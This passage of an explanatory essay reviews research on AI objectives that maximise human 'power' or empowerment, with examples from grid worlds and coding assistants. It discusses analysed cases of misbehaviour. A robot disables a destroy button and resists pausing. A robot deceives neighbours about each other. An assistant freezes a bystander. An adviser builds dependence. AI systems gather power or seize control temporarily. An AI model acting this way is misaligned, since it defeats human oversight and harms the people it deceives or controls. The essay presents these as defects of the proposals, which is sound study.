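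The table compares I with empowerment for a person in several versions of the corridor. Her possible goals are to be in B, in C or in D, ζ is 2, and delay doesn't matter.

| The corridor | Empowerment | I |
|---|---|---|
| She reaches any of three rooms reliably | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| She reaches any of two rooms reliably | 1 | 1 |
| She reaches the room she chose 80% of the time, and each of the others 10% | 0.66 | 0.94 |
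| Every door opens B | 0 | 0 |
| A lottery picks the room | 0 | −1.58 |

The measures rank the corridors in the same order, except that I ranks the lottery below the corridor where every door opens B. They differ much more when the person makes mistakes. Empowerment is a property of the channel between her actions and their results, so it is calculated as if she used that channel perfectly.

Suppose each item on a menu serves a different goal, and she is eleven times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular wrong one. With 10 items, she gets what she wants 55% of the time, and I is 1.6 bits. With 100 items, she succeeds only 10% of the time, and I is 0, as if she had no choice. Empowerment would rise from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would give her the longest menu it could, while Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at about ten items. The encrypting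 box would also score badly on their measure, as long as the robot's model of her included her inability to break the code.

Accounting for mistakes also gives the robot a reason to check its orders. In one example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and her discount factor is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her capability is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, her capability rises to 0.96, but asking again lowers it slightly because she has to wait and may make a mistake while confirming. The robot therefore asks once, whereas a robot maximising ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask.

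Heitzig and Potham also expect their robot to make binding promises, since a person can plan better if she knows how it will react. In the confirmation example, though, they assume that the robot has already committed to obeying. Entering room B will cost the owner the options the robot has been protecting, but the robot obeys because it can't break its promise. Without that promise, it would obey only if it judged that refusing now would make her goal of entering B unattainable, and that this mattered more than the options she would lose.

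### Sharing power between people and over time

A robot that serves several people has to decide whose power matters most. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all the people.

A larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. A person with I bits can in effect attain 2^I goals. When ξ is 1, the robot adds up 1/2^I across all the people and tries to keep the total low.

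Suppose two people share a house and each can attain two goals, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one person with only one attainable goal, her share rises to 1. Her housemate's share stays above 0 however many goals the robot gives him, so the total is always worse. With ξ at 2, the robot would not make that trade even if it benefited three other people. A robot that maximized the sum of everyone's bits would take her only bit to give him two.

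The robot tries to minimise the expected sum over time of γᵗ 2^(−ηP), where t is time, γ is its discount factor and η determines how heavily it weights periods when people's power, P, is low. (This is the simplest version. Another parameter can make the robot more averse to uncertainty.) It then maximises softly, choosing actions at random but favouring better ones. Each extra bit of long-term power makes an action 2^β times as likely, or 32 times when β is 5.

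The robot's choice is soft because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and maximizing it might damage whatever it misses. As a result, the robot sometimes takes an action it considers worse. With β at 5 and only two actions that differ by one bit, it takes the worse one about 3% of the time, which is too often if that action is disastrous.

### Pause buttons, false beliefs and lists of goals

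Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several results that people may not like, including one about switching the robot off. A pause button adds to the owner's power by giving her another choice, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused. A button that destroys the robot makes that loss permanent. For most settings, the robot therefore disables the destroy button and keeps the pause button only if it doesn't expect her to press it too often.

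In their numerical example, the robot's help is worth 10 bits, and it tolerates a chance of about one in eleven that she will pause it at each opportunity. The working in their appendix seems to understate the problem. It raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the objective in the main text doubles the loss with each bit. With ξ and η at 1 and a patient robot, that objective gives a limit of

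1 / (2ᵈ − 1),

where d is the number of bits the robot's help adds. The limit is one in three if the help is worth 2 bits, and about one in a thousand if it is worth 10. Either way, the more useful the robot is, the less it will let people pause it. This is a serious defect in a machine that might be wrong about how useful it is.

The robot may also mislead people about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a shared road if they expected the other to help, but each correctly expects the other to do nothing. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will help, they repair the road and can both attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for differences between how people expect others to behave and how the robot expects them to behave. They also say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase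 people's power overall. But the neighbours would probably object to the deception if they learned of it, and the measure counts their objection only insofar as it affects what they can attain.

The list of possible goals has the same problem as the tiled floor. If the list contains ten goals about tiles in room A and one about each of the other rooms, the robot will give room A the most weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest counting every state of the world as a possible goal instead, but the robot's priorities then depend on how someone defines the states.

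They also suggest a compromise: the robot could learn what a person probably wants and give those goals more weight. This would answer much of the objection to Cannell's proposal, since a choice the owner cares about would count for more than one she would never make. It would also bring back the risk of guessing wrong, which the approach was supposed to avoid. How much weight the guesses should get presumably depends on how good they are, much as the agent in Two Doors should go left once it is confident enough that A is the best room.

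### Helping one person at another's expense

Most experiments in this area include one helper and one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. An assistant moved boxes on a five-by-five grid with walls to help a user, while the bystander tried to reach its own goals. All three were simulated. The assistant either maximised the user's empowerment over three steps or tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and recorded how often the bystander had less empowerment than it would have with an assistant that acted at random.

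| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures near 50% are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues count any fall, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was equally likely to be good or bad would score about 50%. The comparison with random behaviour can also make an assistant look worse than it is. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant did not move the box. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident.

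The bottom row is much clearer. An assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it came near, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, since its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random. In this case a human-empowerment objective was safer for the bystander than inferring the user's goal, though perhaps only because of how the researchers calculated empowerment.

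Maximising empowerment also caused harm. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal square and stayed there for the rest of the run. Its objective did not include harming the bystander, and it had no information that the square mattered to anyone.

In another 110 layouts, the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original objective had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. An objective like Heitzig and Potham's would shift the balance further towards whoever had less power. It would also need a model of every person the assistant might affect, which would be hard to provide outside a grid.

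### From grids to programmers

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of Heitzig and Potham's work, reports the only test of their objective so far, a small simulation with a robot and a person. A locked door stood between the person and her goal. The robot was not given her goal and counted every open square as a place she might want to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

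The last step is the most interesting, because the robot had to recognise that it was an obstacle. But almost any measure of where she could go would reward opening the door, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' simpler method had already produced much the same behaviour. The test also didn't cover pausing, deception or conflicts between people. Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper on estimating their measures at a larger scale.

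*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simpler version of the idea on real people. Programming assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

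The method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of code is. It keeps the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest it. This connects to empowerment because predictable keystrokes carry little information about what the program will become. If the assistant handles them, a larger share of what the programmer types affects the result.

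In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. In tests on harder problems, where a language model played the programmer, the trained assistants raised the success rate by an average of 192% over assistants trained only to imitate the next stretch of code.

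This is good evidence that an assistant can be more helpful by leaving decisions to the user, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a general objective. The assistant never estimates what the programmer can achieve. It uses only a rough upper limit on the influence of her next keystroke. All the problems also came from programming competitions, where the programmer's goal is to pass the tests and nobody else has to use or maintain the code.

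### Options that depend on the helper

Suppose the owner of a household robot has stopped learning her way around town because the robot always gives her good directions. She can get to more places than before, so by Heitzig and Potham's measure her power has probably increased. But she would be lost if the robot failed or started sending her somewhere else.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) measures a person's power by what she can guarantee whatever the AI does. The AI can only give advice, and ε is the share of her behaviour that follows it. If she can reliably reach any room on her own but ε is 30%, she can guarantee reaching the room she wants only 70% of the time, because the advice might always be wrong. The guarantee is no higher if the advice has always been right so far.

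In his model, her reliance changes with use:

ε next time = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades without encouragement. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, someone who starts out independent follows the advice 65% of the time after ten rounds. An adviser that earns approval in every round can therefore gain by making the person dependent first, if the relationship lasts long enough to make up for the effort. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds, but not when they last fifteen.

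Oberman's example shows why the choice of measure matters, though it doesn't show that a machine built to empower people would do the same, because Oberman's adviser pursues approval. A machine that counts everything people can do with its help has little reason to keep them able to manage without it. One that counts only what they can guarantee even if it behaves as badly as possible would hardly ever help, because nearly any help people come to rely on reduces what they can guarantee. Heitzig and Potham propose a middle course, in which the robot assumes a small chance that it will break down or turn against people and so has a reason to leave them some independence.

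### Whether the helper would gather power

If an AI's final goal is to empower humans, having more power itself would usually help it reach that goal. Cannell thinks altruistic machines would therefore also begin by seeking power for themselves. He expects such an AI to focus first on improving itself, since that would let it do more for people later. For a while, its plans would look much like a selfish machine's, and nobody could tell the two apart from what they said or did. He hopes that inspecting the machine's inner workings and testing it in simulated worlds could reveal the difference.

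Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A robot that does research and shares its results may still gain more power than the people it is helping, because some results may be too hard for them to understand and use. They think it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is also rising. It becomes a problem if the robot's measure is mistaken, because people may by then be too weak to correct it.

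Their objective discourages the robot from taking power away from people, even temporarily. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power, so that each year adds 1/8 to the sum the robot tries to minimize (with ξ and η at 1). If the robot leaves her with no choice for a year, that year adds 1 instead. However much power it gives her afterwards, it can reduce what each later year adds by at most 1/8, so it needs at least seven years to offset the increase. If she starts with 10 bits, it needs more than a thousand years. An agent that preserves only its own options has no such reason to avoid taking power from people.

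This protection is strong when the robot compares taking control with leaving things as they are. It is weaker if the robot expects people to lose their power anyway, perhaps to another AI or through their own mistakes, because seizing control for a year could then look like the smaller loss. The robot would judge this using its own model of what people would do, and Heitzig and Potham warn that such a model could be convenient but inaccurate.

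Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent, and say their method avoids this risk because it focuses on people. That seems right for a program that finishes lines of code, since it has no long-term plans. But power would still be useful to a machine that plans years ahead, even if concern for people changed what the machine would do with it.

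Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a limit instead of a goal. The AI would do ordinary work for its user, but only in ways that it doesn't expect to reduce people's power in the long run. Such an AI would have no reason to gather power for the sake of people's options, although its work might still give it a reason to gather power. They note that this limit may sometimes be impossible to satisfy, and the designers would then have to decide what the AI should do.
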